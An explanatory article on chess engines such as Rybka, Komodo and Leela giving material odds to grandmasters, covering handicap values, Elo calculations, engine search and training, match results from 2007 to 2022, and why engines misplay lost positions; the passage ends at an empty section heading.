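# Chess engines giving odds to grandmasters, and what this shows about their play outside normal positions

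## What an odds match is and what it tests

An odds match, or handicap match, is a chess match in which the stronger side accepts a disadvantage before play begins. It may start without one of its pieces, or allow its opponent extra moves. The stronger side is called the odds-giver and its opponent the odds-receiver. Such games were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when masters played amateurs for stakes and the amateurs wanted a reasonable chance of winning. According to *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015), the American master Paul Morphy played only odds matches after his successes in Europe. Before modern ratings, players described their strength by the handicap they needed against the best players, as golfers still do.

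Odds games had almost disappeared among people when chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess, revived them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and engines have since improved so much that a level game against a person yields almost no information. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, write in their FAQ that they can hardly place it on the human rating scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. When the engine starts without a knight or a rook, the results vary again. From 2007 the engine Rybka played grandmasters (holders of the game's highest title) at odds. Komodo followed, and since late 2023 versions of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) have played odds games against anyone on the website Lichess.

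Much of the record comes from Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who co-wrote Komodo. He now runs Leela's odds bots on his home computers, chooses their networks and tunes their settings. He is probably the best-informed source on these matches, but he is also involved in them.

### Kinds of odds and their size

Players name a missing piece by its starting square. The letters a to h label the columns from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 label the rows from White's side to Black's. White's queenside knight starts on b1, and the black pawn in front of the kingside bishop starts on f7.

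The classic small handicap is pawn and move, in which the odds-giver plays Black, and so moves second, without the f7 pawn. Losing that pawn exposes the king, whereas losing any other pawn would give the odds-giver some compensation by opening a line for a rook, bishop or queen. At pawn and two moves, the odds-receiver also makes two moves at the start. At exchange odds, the odds-giver starts without a rook and the odds-receiver without a knight. When Komodo gave these odds to the grandmaster Sergei Movsesian in 2015, it played White without the a1 rook. Movsesian played without the b8 knight and started with his queen's rook on that square, so neither side could castle queenside.

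Next come the odds of a whole piece, which can be a knight (b1 or g1), a rook (normally a1, which leaves kingside castling possible) or the queen. Two knights, or a queen in return for the opponent's knight, fill the wide gap between rook and queen odds. The Leela team's bots give up both bishops or neither. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, and the team explains in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) that losing just one distorts the pawn structure far beyond the opening.

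Beginners learn to count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Kaufman warned in 1999 that these values are not always reliable, in an article that appears in the U.S. Chess Trust's *The Frank Berry U.S. Championship is Coming Up (May 13-21)*. In December 2025, after a tournament in Jerusalem where Leela gave odds to masters, he wrote in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* that the familiar values are for the endgame and have no bearing on the initial position. His own estimates set the f-pawn at 1.

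| Missing piece | Textbook value | Kaufman, December 2025 | Leela Chess Zero, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 (the f-pawn) | not given |
| Knight | 3 | about 3 | 3.0 |
| Bishop | 3 | about 3.5 | 7.0 for the pair |
| Rook | 5 | about 4, perhaps slightly more | 4.6 |
| Queen | 9 | about 8 | 9.0 |

The rook loses the most value proportionally in the change. It starts in a corner behind its own pawns and may do nothing for many moves, while a knight can come out on move one. The rook reaches its textbook value only when pieces leave the board and files open. Kaufman concludes that rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds. Both scales are rough judgements in round numbers, and their values for the queen differ by a full point.

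### Ratings and time controls

Chess measures playing strength in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo. The system, which Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chess Players, Past and Present*, sets out along with a section on handicap play, turns a difference in rating into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. In its usual modern form, a player who is D points ahead expects to score

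E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game. Equal players expect 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. On the list of FIDE, the international federation, grandmasters generally stand at 2500 or above and international masters at about 2400.

A performance rating uses the same formula in reverse to find the Elo that would predict a set of results. Suppose an engine giving rook odds scores 15 points from 20 games against opponents who average 2400. That is 75%, or three points won for every one lost. The logarithm of 3 to base 10 is 0.477, and 400 times that is 191, so the engine's performance rating is 2400 + 191 = 2591. Without its rook, it did as well as a 2591 player would have done with a full set of pieces. If it had won all 20 games, the formula would have given no finite rating, which is a problem when engines play people without giving odds.

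Ratings only have meaning within the pool of players that produced them. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman calculated performance ratings for the bot that gives queen-for-knight odds. From the same games, he got about 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2582 on its blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's blitz scale and 3036 on Chess.com's.

The time control also matters. Players write 3'+2" to mean three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds added per move. From fastest to slowest, the classes are bullet, blitz, rapid and classical. Small increments matter a lot in odds games because the games are long. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the queen-for-knight bot, so one added second per move gave them over a minute extra on a three-minute clock. Kaufman expects the bot's results to fall noticeably with each extra minute of starting time or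 second of increment.

A piece has no fixed value in Elo points. Gersenson listed approximate values in 2015: 450 for pawn and move, 500 for the exchange, 600 for pawn and two moves, 1100 for a knight, 1400 for a rook and 2000 for a queen. Kaufman, in *Human odds games*, bases his estimates on his own games at roughly ten minutes a side. Someone who breaks even with him at knight odds is rated about 1800, at rook odds 1600, and at queen odds 1000. He has put his own strength at about 2400, which makes the knight worth 600 points and the queen 1400. An extra piece matters less between weaker players because they lose pieces by oversight anyway. The Leela Chess Zero team, comparing one handicap with another, estimates about 70 Elo per point of material. By that estimate, giving a rook instead of a knight would weaken the bot by about 110 points, compared with 200 on Kaufman's scale and 300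 on Gersenson's.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine needs an evaluation, a number estimating how good a position is for one side, and a search, which calculates future moves and replies. Evaluations used to be measured in pawns. Stockfish now ties them to results, so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. An update in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) fitted this scale to about two million games and gave a 98% draw rate for an evaluation of 0.0 with roughly three quarters of the material still on the board. The model is based on games Stockfish played against itself, so its probabilities apply to opponents of equal strength. The developers point out that against a weak opponent, Stockfish can win even from a position it evaluates as negative.

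Stockfish and Komodo use a search method called alpha-beta. The engine considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, then evaluates the resulting positions. It picks the move that gives it the best result after the opponent's best reply. Alpha-beta saves work by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. If one move guarantees a score of +0.3 and a single reply to another move already brings the score down to −1.0, the engine can discard the second move without examining the remaining replies. Stockfish adds much riskier shortcuts, and at great depth it follows only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available each turn.

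Leela descends from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at Google's DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won their match without losing a game. It could search so few because a neural network guided its search. The network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is the expected result. Leela can express that result as a win/draw/loss estimate (WDL), which gives a separate probability for each outcome.

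The search then builds a tree of positions, or nodes, one visit at a time. At each position along the way it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P is its policy probability and c is a constant. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the rule in this form. Take a position with 100 visits, and let c be 1. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.5 and 80 visits totals about 0.16. Another with Q = 0, P = 0.2 and only 9 visits totals 0.20, so the next visit goes there, although the first move looks better so far. Once the visits run out, the engine plays the move that received most of them. The same rule governs the opponent's turns in the tree, using the same network. Leela in its standard form thus expects replies as good as its own.

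### Learning from games against itself

No one taught Leela's original networks any chess beyond the rules. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, training began with random self-play games, and volunteers' computers supplied the games. After each batch, training moves the value, which is the network's expected result, towards the actual result. If the network expected 0.2 and the game ended in a win, which counts as 1, the error to reduce is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Training also moves the policy towards the share of search visits each move received. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

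In self-play, both players are the same network and start from a position that most experts believe is a draw with best play, so neither has much chance to get far ahead. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports that White scored 54.1% in self-play at the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with one minute per move. In 100 Leela games at full strength, Joshi counted 0.05 decisive games for every draw, or about 95 draws.

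Training games are decisive more often than that, because a network learns little from constant draws. The engine picks some moves partly at random, which raised Joshi's ratio to 1.38, or about 58 decisive games in 100. Leela's training has therefore included many lost positions. But those games began with equal armies, and the losing side fell behind through errors, usually with the pieces already in play. A position with one white knight missing and everything else on its starting square would almost never come up.

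A network's training distribution is the range of positions and opponents it meets in training. How well a network plays outside that range varies. At one extreme, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that learned chess cannot play Go well, even though AlphaZero's method mastered chess, shogi and Go. Odds chess is much closer to normal chess, with the same board, rules and kinds of pieces.

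### What the matches ask

A position is objectively lost if the opponent wins with perfect play, whatever the odds-giver does. A missing pawn leaves the odds-giver somewhere near the border between a draw and a loss. A missing knight puts the odds-giver well into losing territory, and Kaufman calls the starting position at queen-for-knight odds "a resignable position". Nobody has solved chess from the opening, so these judgments rest on engine evaluations and long experience. If a position is lost, every move loses against perfect play, so by that standard alone a stubborn defence is no better than a quick collapse. The engine's chances depend entirely on its human opponent's errors.

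The matches test whether an engine's strength in balanced positions carries over to games it starts at a disadvantage. Such positions are ones that the engine's designers rarely considered or that rarely came up in its training. The engine also chooses moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would, but the opponent is far weaker and will miss things it never would. Either problem could cause a bad result, but a knight may also simply be too much to give a grandmaster, however well the engine plays. Joshi writes that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when the engines started a knight, rook or queen down, though such players had no chance against them in level games.

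## Handicap matches before engines were rebuilt for them, 2007 to 2021

Larry Kaufman joined the Rybka team at the start of 2007, aiming to have the engine give pawn and move to a grandmaster in a serious match. Over the next fifteen years he helped run a long series of public odds matches, first with Rybka and then with Komodo. The programmers changed a few settings for these matches and wrote small opening books for the odds positions, but otherwise grandmasters faced much the same engines that anyone could buy.

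The table lists the matches with known scores, giving the engine's points first.

| Date | Match | Odds | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka–Ehlvest | one pawn, Rybka White | 45'+10" | 5.5–2.5 |
| August 2007 | Rybka–Benjamin | one pawn, alternating colours | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| 2007 or 2008 | Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | one pawn, Rybka Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| January 2008 | Rybka–Benjamin | draw and move | 90'+30" | 7–1 by normal scoring |
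| July 2008 | Rybka–Dzindzichashvili | pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2.5–1.5 |
| September 2008 | Rybka–Milov | White pieces, pawn and move, exchange | 90'+30" | 3.5–4.5 |
| August 2015 | Komodo–Neuman | two pawns, pawn and move | 45'+15" | 2–4 |
| September 2015 | Komodo–Movsesian | pawn and move, exchange | 45'+15" | 4.5–1.5 |
| January 2016 | Komodo–Nakamura | different in each game | 45'+15" | 2.5–1.5 |
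| April 2020 | Komodo–Smerdon | knight | 15'+10" | 1–5 |
| November 2020 | Komodo Dragon–Nakamura | two pawns, Dragon White | rapid | 6.5–1.5 |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon–Wirig | knight | 15'+10" | 3–6 |
| November 2021 | Komodo Dragon–Perelshteyn | knight | 15'+10", less for Dragon | 2–4 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon–Finegold | knight | 15'+10", Dragon 3'+2" | 2–4 |

### Rybka, 2007 and 2008

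Kaufman raised the odds in steps. Against Jaan Ehlvest, Rybka played White in all eight games and gave up a different pawn in each. Against Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, it again gave up a different pawn each time but played Black in half the games, so Benjamin also had the first move in those. The terms in Chess Daily News' *man and pawn odd versus rybka* show that Benjamin chose the slower time control and that Rybka's side was prepared to lose. Rybka won narrowly. The official score includes a game that its operators forfeited because of an invalid setting, and Kaufman (2008), in *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*, gives the score as 5–3 if the replay is counted instead. Roman Dzindzichashvili, once among the world's top ten, then played White in all eight games and drew the match 4–4.

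Benjamin played his second match, in January 2008, at "draw and move" odds, with all the pieces on the board. He had White in every game, and a draw counted as a win for him. Rybka won six games and drew two, for a score of 6–2 under the match rules and 7–1 by normal scoring. *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (Banks, 2022) collects the games. In one of the draws, the pawns locked early, and the players shuffled their rooks and kings back and forth for much of the game's roughly 140 moves.

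In the same discussion, Kaufman calculated a performance rating for Rybka. A score of seven points to one corresponds to a lead of 338 Elo, and he valued the first move at 35 Elo. Benjamin was rated about 2600, which put Rybka at 2600 + 338 + 35 = 2973. This is a more direct measure of Rybka's strength against people than the other matches give, because there was no missing material to convert into Elo.

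Dzindzichashvili's tied match led to a tiebreak at full pawn-and-move odds. He fell ill during a first attempt and lost three games, which Kaufman did not count. The tiebreak restarted on 28 July 2008, with Rybka 3 running on an eight-core computer. Kaufman set its contempt to 60, meaning 60% of a pawn. Contempt makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. The setting was meant to stop Rybka from accepting a draw once Dzindzichashvili had lost most of his starting advantage.

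Rybka won one game and drew three, which met Kaufman's goal, but the games were closer than the score. In game three Dzindzichashvili's advantage grew to about two pawns, but he was short of time and unsure how to break through, so he offered a draw. Kaufman later had Rybka play out the final position at three seconds per move, and White won. In game four Dzindzichashvili reached an advantage of +1.36, which Kaufman considered decisive, and then lost most of it. Kaufman wrote that a standard tournament time control might have changed the result.

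Two months later, Vadim Milov played Rybka at such a time control. Milov had a rating of 2705 and stood 28th in the world. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, divides the eight games by handicap:

- With only the White pieces as his advantage, Milov lost one game and drew one.
- At pawn and move, he won one and drew one.
- At exchange odds, he won one and drew three.

Milov won the match 4.5–3.5. Until then Rybka had lost only one match to a human, at knight odds against a FIDE master, two ranks below grandmaster. In its loss at pawn and move, the position closed up and Rybka made waiting moves while Milov prepared an attack on its king. According to Kaufman, Rybka often blocked the position when it was behind in material, to make a draw more likely. He also thought he had been too generous in offering pawn and move to an elite grandmaster with so much time to think.

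The exchange odds had a flaw. Rybka could not castle queenside without its a1 rook, while Milov could do so quickly because he had no knight on b8, and he did in two of the four games. Kaufman proposed barring the odds-receiver from castling queenside in future, and the Komodo team later adopted that rule.

He also tried to estimate Rybka's strength from the whole match. Based on games between engines, he valued the White pieces at 50 Elo, pawn and move at 500 and the exchange at 450, for an average of 363 over the eight games. He added this to Milov's rating and subtracted a little because Rybka lost the match, which gave about 3025. This is close to the 2973 estimated from the draw-odds match, although Rybka had improved in between and the Elo values for the handicaps were extrapolated from fast games.

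### Komodo against Neuman and Movsesian, 2015

Komodo 9 played with these handicaps in Prague in August 2015. Its first opponent was Petr Neuman, rated 2464, and it gave him two pawns, c2 and f2, in five of the six games. Komodo drew the first two, one of them by sacrificing a knight for an attack. According to Gersenson, who organised the matches, Neuman then built a solid pawn structure, exchanged pieces and won the next three games in endgames where his extra pawns were decisive. Neuman asked for a more competitive last game, so Komodo gave him pawn and move instead and won in 34 moves.

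Movsesian, rated nearly 200 points higher than Neuman, did worse in September with smaller odds. Neuman took 4 points out of 5 with two extra pawns, whereas Movsesian drew two games and lost two against Komodo with one extra pawn (pawn and move), and drew one and lost one at exchange odds. For these two players, the size of the handicap mattered more than the difference in rating.

### Nakamura against Komodo, January 2016

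Komodo's next well-known opponent was Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster in the world's top ten with a rating of 2787. They played four games on Chess.com on 6 and 7 January 2016, each with a different handicap. Komodo played with its contempt set to 40. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) gives Komodo's evaluations, along with Kaufman's notes on three of the games.

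**Game 1.** Komodo played Black without the f7 pawn and evaluated its disadvantage at 1.5 pawns. Nakamura exchanged queens on move six. Kaufman thought this was a poor way to play for a win, because it gave up any attack on Komodo's exposed king. Komodo then sacrificed two more pawns for an attack, and Nakamura gave back a piece for pawns to reach an endgame he expected to hold. Komodo ended up with a bishop for two pawns and evaluated its advantage at 0.85 pawns, but Nakamura had a fortress, a position the stronger side cannot break into. They drew after 54 moves. Kaufman criticised one of Komodo's late exchanges for making the draw too easy. He blamed the engine's assumption that its opponent will find every move it finds.

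In game 2, Komodo played White without the f2 pawn. It put its disadvantage at 0.65, less than half the figure for playing Black without the f7 pawn. Its evaluation was 0.00 by move 29 and stayed at or near that until the end. Komodo pushed a pawn to d7, one step from becoming a queen, but Nakamura kept giving check with his rook and they drew by repetition on move 56.

In game 3, Komodo played White at exchange odds, and the evaluation was 1.44 pawns in Nakamura's favour. Nakamura thought this was his best chance, and by move 12 his advantage was nearly two pawns. Kaufman expected Komodo to lose. On move 14 Nakamura overlooked a way for Komodo to win back the exchange, but he still had a much better position. He later sacrificed a knight for an attack that Kaufman thought would probably have beaten any human. Komodo gave the piece back and drew by perpetual check. Kaufman noted that grandmasters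 had now played Komodo 11 times at exchange odds without a win.

In game 4, material was equal, but Nakamura started with pawns on e4 and d4 and a knight on f3, and it was still his move, so in effect he had four moves in a row. Kaufman judged this a bigger handicap than the f2 pawn but smaller than the f7 pawn or the exchange. Nakamura used his moves to take space, and by move 15 little of the advantage was left. After 20 moves the game looked like an ordinary King's Indian, a common opening, with normal chances for both sides. Komodo outplayed him in the endgame, and he resigned on move 58.

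Komodo won the match 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. In *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, lucasart (2016) took the last game as proof that people cannot exploit dynamic advantages such as faster development. Laskos ran a better test in the same thread, playing Komodo with plenty of time against Komodo with little time, which stood in for the human. From normal openings, the version with more time scored 87.6% over 2,000 games, a lead of 339 Elo.

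Laskos then gave the faster version one of two handicaps that Komodo evaluated almost equally, at a little over 0.9 pawns. It scored 25.8% with extra moves at the start and 34.0% with its opponent missing the b7 pawn, so the extra moves were worth 155 Elo to it and the pawn 223. By this measure, Nakamura's handicap in game four was smaller than Komodo's evaluation suggested. However, the "human" was still an engine, and people may differ from it in ways the simulation could not show.

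Komodo played only one game at each of the four handicaps, so the match also couldn't settle how it would do at any one of them. Kaufman wrote in the thread that it was far from clear who would win a longer match at pawn and move. He expected the top engine to beat even the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at those odds within a few years, with most games drawn.

### Leela and Naroditsky, 2018

The earlier matches had tested classical engines at odds of up to two pawns. In December 2018 Lichess arranged a match between the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky and Leela, then still a new engine. Lichess announced in *GM Daniel Naroditsky takes on Leela Chess Zero* that Leela would give odds of between two pawns and a piece. It planned two games at ten minutes plus one second per move, four at three minutes plus one second, and eight at one minute with no increment, with more if time allowed.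 This was an ordinary version of Leela that had not been trained on games it began a piece down.

Neither the announcement nor Kaufman's later remarks about Naroditsky give a score, so the match is little evidence of how much Leela could give him. In March 2020, in a reply to Laskos (2020) in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, Kaufman wrote that he, his son Ray and Naroditsky had all found Leela's early networks, the 10,000 series, very good at handicap play. He added that all the later ones were awful at it. Laskos, a much weaker player, also found the early networks nastier opponents than Komodo when he received odds.

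The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon wrote a preview, *Komodo vs Smerdon*, before playing Komodo at knight odds. A comment under it, apparently his own, reports much the same. The commenter had practised against recent versions of Leela and found them much weaker at odds than other engines. Stockfish was only slightly better, and Komodo was the best, even on a weak machine. He had heard that the early networks did well, perhaps because they had not yet learned the value of a knight. This evidence comes from informal games, but several strong players agreed that Leela had become worse at giving odds as it became stronger at normal chess.

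### Smerdon against Komodo, April 2020

In *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, Kaufman announced the match as the first outside blitz in which a grandmaster would receive knight odds. Smerdon, whose FIDE rating was 2508 in standard chess and 2562 in rapid, had not played a serious game since 2017. They agreed on six rapid games on Chess.com, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo had White in every game and started without the b1 knight and the g1 knight in alternate games.

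The Komodo team chose a version that used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the same kind of search as Leela's. Kaufman believed this helped more against people than contempt did, though he had not tested it in a controlled experiment. The engine ran on a 32-core computer that cost about $7,000.

Predictions varied widely. Smerdon weighed Komodo's lead of about 900 Elo, which implies an expected score of more than 99%, against his extra knight, which is enough to win with good play. About three quarters of forecasters expected Komodo to win. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who has written about engines, was among those who thought Smerdon would not manage even a draw, while Nigel Short, a former challenger for the world title, expected Smerdon to win. Few people expected a close match, and Smerdon suspected that most had considered only the rating gap or only the knight.

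Kaufman was more cautious than most of the engine's supporters. He valued a knight at nearly four pawns in the opening, or about 3.5 after allowing for the first move, and thought Komodo would need a major breakthrough to win. After test games against himself and his son, he estimated that Komodo without a knight played about as well as a person rated 2400. A player of that strength would be expected to score 2.1 points out of six against Smerdon, who was rated 2508, and Kaufman forecast a 4–2 win for Smerdon.

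Komodo scored its only point in the first game, when Smerdon blundered away his extra piece early in the opening. With material level, Komodo won easily. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon calls this the first official win by an engine over a grandmaster in a rapid game at knight odds.

Smerdon began to simplify in the second game, where he gave up a pawn to exchange queens early. On move 27 he used almost all his remaining time on a move that gave up a second pawn to exchange a pair of rooks. In the third game he gave up a good bishop to force the queens off. From then on he looked for exchanges, even if they were not necessarily the objectively strongest moves, because each one made his extra knight count for more and left Komodo with fewer ways to create problems.

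Overnight Kaufman changed some settings, mainly to make Komodo avoid the French Defence, in which Black answers 1.e4 with a pawn on e6. Both men thought it made Smerdon's task much easier. But Smerdon had also prepared the Stonewall Dutch, in which Black sets up a wall of pawns on d5, e6 and f5, and he used it in all three games on the second day. Before the match he had listed the positions he wanted to avoid:

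- those where Komodo had much more space
- those that became open and tactical straight from the opening
- those where bishops were worth more than knights, especially with Komodo holding both its bishops against one bishop and two knights

The Stonewall avoids all of them. Its usual drawback is a bishop stuck behind Black's own pawns, but Smerdon realised that in this match the bad bishop would be an extra piece.

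The fourth game went according to plan. In the fifth, Smerdon gave up a pawn on move 26 to exchange all the queens and rooks, then found the endgame harder to win than he had expected. He eventually walked his king along White's back rank to attack the pawns from behind, and mated on move 103. In the sixth game, both sides set up a Stonewall, which took almost all the tactics out of the position, and Smerdon mated on move 85. The final score was 5–1.

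In *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, Doggers reports that Kaufman considered a full knight too much to give a grandmaster at 15'+10". Kaufman thought Smerdon's wins had been relatively easy, apart from the fifth game. In later posts about the match, he argued that Komodo needed something in return for the knight, such as an extra pawn, a ban on the opponent castling, or Chess960, which shuffles the starting position and so makes opening preparation of little use. In *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"*, Kaufman kept the knight odds for a 16-game match with Alex Lenderman but gave Komodo compensation of this kind.

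### Komodo Dragon, 2020 to 2022

In late 2020 the Komodo team released Komodo Dragon, which used a neural network for evaluation but kept Komodo's search. That November it played Nakamura at two-pawn odds in rapid and won 6.5–1.5. Komodo 9 had scored only one point from five against Neuman at two pawns, although his rating was more than 300 points below Nakamura's. The engine had improved in those five years, but the Nakamura games were also faster, so it is unclear from these matches how much of the better result was due to Dragon.

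Dragon had White throughout. Nordlandia (2020) objected in *Dragon versus Nakamura* that Nakamura should have had the first move. In *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*, Kaufman agreed that moving first makes a big difference in handicap games, especially when the f-pawn is missing.

The team then returned to full knight odds. In July 2021 Dragon played nine games against Anthony Wirig, a grandmaster rated 2516. The two sides agreed to count draws as wins for Dragon, which won the match 5–4 with one win, four draws and four losses. Under normal scoring it would have lost 3–6.

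Dragon did much worse without the b1 knight than without the g1 knight, scoring 0.5 out of four games compared with 2.5 out of five, though nine games is a small sample. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match* (2021), Kaufman traces the difference to a particular opening. If White plays 1.e4, Black can reply with a pawn to d5, and after an exchange of pawns the black queen stands in the centre. White's queenside knight would normally come out to c3 and gain time by attacking the queen. Without that knight, 1.e4 works less well, and in Kaufman's view the other first moves do not set Black enough problems. The odds-giver can also castle one move sooner when the g1 knight is missing. Kaufman thought the g1 knight should in theory be more valuable, but the openings that follow matter more.

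Eugene Perelshteyn beat Dragon 4–2 in November 2021, the same ratio as Wirig's. Dragon had used about half its time against Wirig, and the team cut its thinking time further for this match. Kaufman explained in *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn, knight odds match* that when Dragon was a knight down in his simulations, it gained nothing from thinking longer than it would in blitz. Against Ben Finegold in January 2022, the difference was five to one. In *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, Smith (2022) quotes Kaufman as saying that Dragon had also given the easier g1 knight in four of the six games.

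*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Dragon's combined record in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters as three wins, eight draws and ten losses, or 7 points out of 21. Dragon scored three of those points against Wirig and two against Perelshteyn, which leaves two out of six against Finegold. It therefore scored one third in each match, although Finegold was rated 70 points below Wirig and Dragon had gained experience between those two matches.

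### How much an engine could give a grandmaster

By the end of 2021, match results gave a rough scale of the odds engines could give grandmasters. Engines had drawn with or beaten strong grandmasters at pawn odds, and Komodo had done so at exchange odds. Dragon could give Nakamura two pawns in rapid if it also had White. At knight odds, grandmasters rated around 2500 won every match by normal scoring, and no engine had played a grandmaster or international master at anything slower than rapid. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says that the first such attempt was Benjamin's match with Leela in January 2025.

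In January 2022, Kaufman estimated Komodo's strength at knight odds in reply to a question from Picado (2022) in *What is Komodo Average rating at Knight odds Vs Humans*. He counted 29 rapid games in which Dragon won nine, drew nine and lost 11 against opponents with an average rating of 2450, for a performance rating of 2426. He thought that a 2450-rated opponent who was not a blitz specialist would by then be about an even match.

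The average combines Dragon's results against grandmasters with much better ones against weaker players. Outside the three grandmaster matches, Dragon played eight games against an international master rated 2377 and Kaufman's son, rated 2255, winning six, drawing one and losing one. Against the grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2490, it scored one third, which corresponds to a performance rating of only about 2370. This is close to Kaufman's estimate of 2400 for the older Komodo before it met Smerdon.

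Even 21 games are too few to measure Dragon's strength at these odds precisely. With that mix of wins, draws and losses, its 33% score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its long-run score could plausibly have been anywhere from 18% to 49%. That corresponds to an Elo rating between about 2230 and 2480, or from much weaker than the grandmasters to nearly their equal. The calculation also treats the games as one experiment, although the missing knight, the time odds and Dragon's settings varied. The earlier matches had only four to nine games each and often changed the handicap along the way.

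Kaufman excluded his own games from the count because he had inside knowledge, and Smerdon's because they were played against the older engine. An international master whose games Picado had posted asked not to be included.

Tests between engines allowed much larger samples, but their results differed from those against people. In 2022 Kaufman had Dragon, with a special network, give knight odds to the old Rybka 2.3.2a in 1,000 blitz games. Dragon scored 37%, and Stockfish scored 29.25% in a separate match. Kaufman, who rated that Rybka at about 2961 in rapid on a single processor thread, said he would once have thought this impossible. If that rating carried over to blitz, Dragon's score would give it a performance rating of about 2870, over 400 points above its result against people. The two ratings come from different pools, but a gap this large suggests that people with an extra knight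 are harder to beat than their ratings imply. Smerdon had shown that one way to use the extra knight is to exchange pieces and keep the position closed.

Opinions differed on how strong a player an engine could beat at knight odds. Before the Smerdon match, Laskos had written that beating the best players at tournament speed with those odds might be out of reach for engines as they were then built. He thought someone could in theory design an engine specifically to beat people by setting five or six deep tactical puzzles in every game. Kaufman expected an engine to win a rapid match at knight odds against a 2500 grandmaster before long. After the Finegold match, he noted that Dragon was already avoiding defeat in most of its games with grandmasters but rarely winning, and would need some sort of breakthrough to beat those rated above 2500.

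## Why an engine built for balanced positions misplays lost ones

In an objectively lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so by that standard none is a mistake. Annotators mark bad moves with a question mark and good ones with an exclamation mark, and Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, points out that only the question mark can have a meaning in game theory. A bad move can throw away a win or a draw, but no move can turn a lost position into a draw. An engine can therefore misplay a lost position only by making the win easier than necessary for an opponent who might go wrong.

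Donkers's thesis on how programs can use knowledge of their opponents describes a game with five matches that shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player wins by taking one, which leaves four. All the second player's replies are then equally bad, because each leaves three or fewer and the first player can take the rest.

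Now suppose the first player chooses at random from that point on. The second player's three replies are equal in game theory, but they give different chances of winning against this opponent. Taking one match leaves three, and the first player wins only by taking all three, so the second player wins two times in three. Taking two matches wins half the time, and taking three always loses.

### Kaissa against Duchess, 1977

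The best-known chess example comes from the second world computer championship, in Toronto in August 1977. Kaissa, the Soviet program that was the reigning champion, had Black against Duke University's Duchess. Kaissa was a pawn down after 33 moves, according to the game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977*. Each side still had a queen and a rook, and White had two bishops against Black's bishop and knight.

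Duchess then gave check with its queen on a8. The obvious answer was 34...Kg7, moving the king out of check. Kaissa instead played 34...Re8, and the queen took the rook for nothing. Kaissa lost on move 48.

Afterwards the programmers entered the king move, and Kaissa produced the line it had avoided:

- 35.Qf8+ puts the queen next to the king, and Black has to take it.
- 36.Bh6+ attacks the king on its new square. Black blocks with 36...Bg7, and moving the king back to g8 would not help.
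- 37.Rc8+ gives check along the back rank. Black can put the queen in the way and then the rook, but White's rook takes both, and the second capture is mate.

None of the spectators had seen the line. It is nine moves long, counting each side's moves separately, and for most of it White seems to have given away a queen.

An engine that assumes the best reply will give up a rook rather than allow mate. But the king move could have been better if there was a chance that Duchess would miss the mate. Suppose Kaissa would score 0.01 points on average after giving up the rook, and 0.2 after the king move if Duchess missed the mate. If the chance of missing it is one half, the king move scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 on average, ten times as much as the rook move. The two moves are equal when the chance is 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%, and giving up the rook is better when the chance is lower.

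The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, but it should not be much higher, since Kaissa was already worse. Replying to Kaufman (2024) in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, forum member Uri Blass judged that the king move gives only a small practical chance of saving the game against a strong grandmaster. He also found that modern engines still give up the rook, including KomodoDragon even with Monte Carlo tree search. Blass expected Leela's knight-odds bot to find the king move but did not report testing it.

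### An opponent as strong as the engine

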